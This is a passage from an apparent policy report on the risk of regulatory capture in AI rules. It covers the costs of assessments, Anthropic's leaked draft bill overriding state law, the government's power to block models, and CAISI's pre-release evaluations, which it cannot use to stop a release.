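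Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. This could happen, for example, if the cost of assessments favored large companies. An annual assessment costing $10 million would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with sales of $10 billion, but 10% at one with sales of $100 million. Rules that apply only to the developers of the most powerful models would largely avoid this problem, provided the threshold does not fall over time to include smaller companies.

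Companies can also capture the rules by writing them. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, and that leaked in the autumn, offers some evidence for this concern. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Nathan Calvin's objection that the bill would override significant parts of state law and set an "enormously high bar" for the government to block a model. Mowshowitz thought the bill was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways, but not clearly better than passing nothing. In June, Anthropic had argued that Congress should override state laws only with federal rules at least as strict. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better, but defended its wider record by listing decisions that had cost it money, including its support for California's safety law.

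The leaked bill is better evidence of capture than Anthropic's support for regulation, since a company can benefit from a rule that is also good for the public. The blocking power in the November plan is evidence against capture, because the government could use it against Anthropic as easily as against a rival. The strength of that evidence depends on the wording of the law: how much proof the government needs before it can act, who chooses and pays the evaluators, and whether officials or developers set the thresholds.

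The government would also need enough staff to use the power. In the American framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, CAISI must evaluate each frontier model before release but cannot block the release. If CAISI misses the deadline, the developer may release the model anyway.
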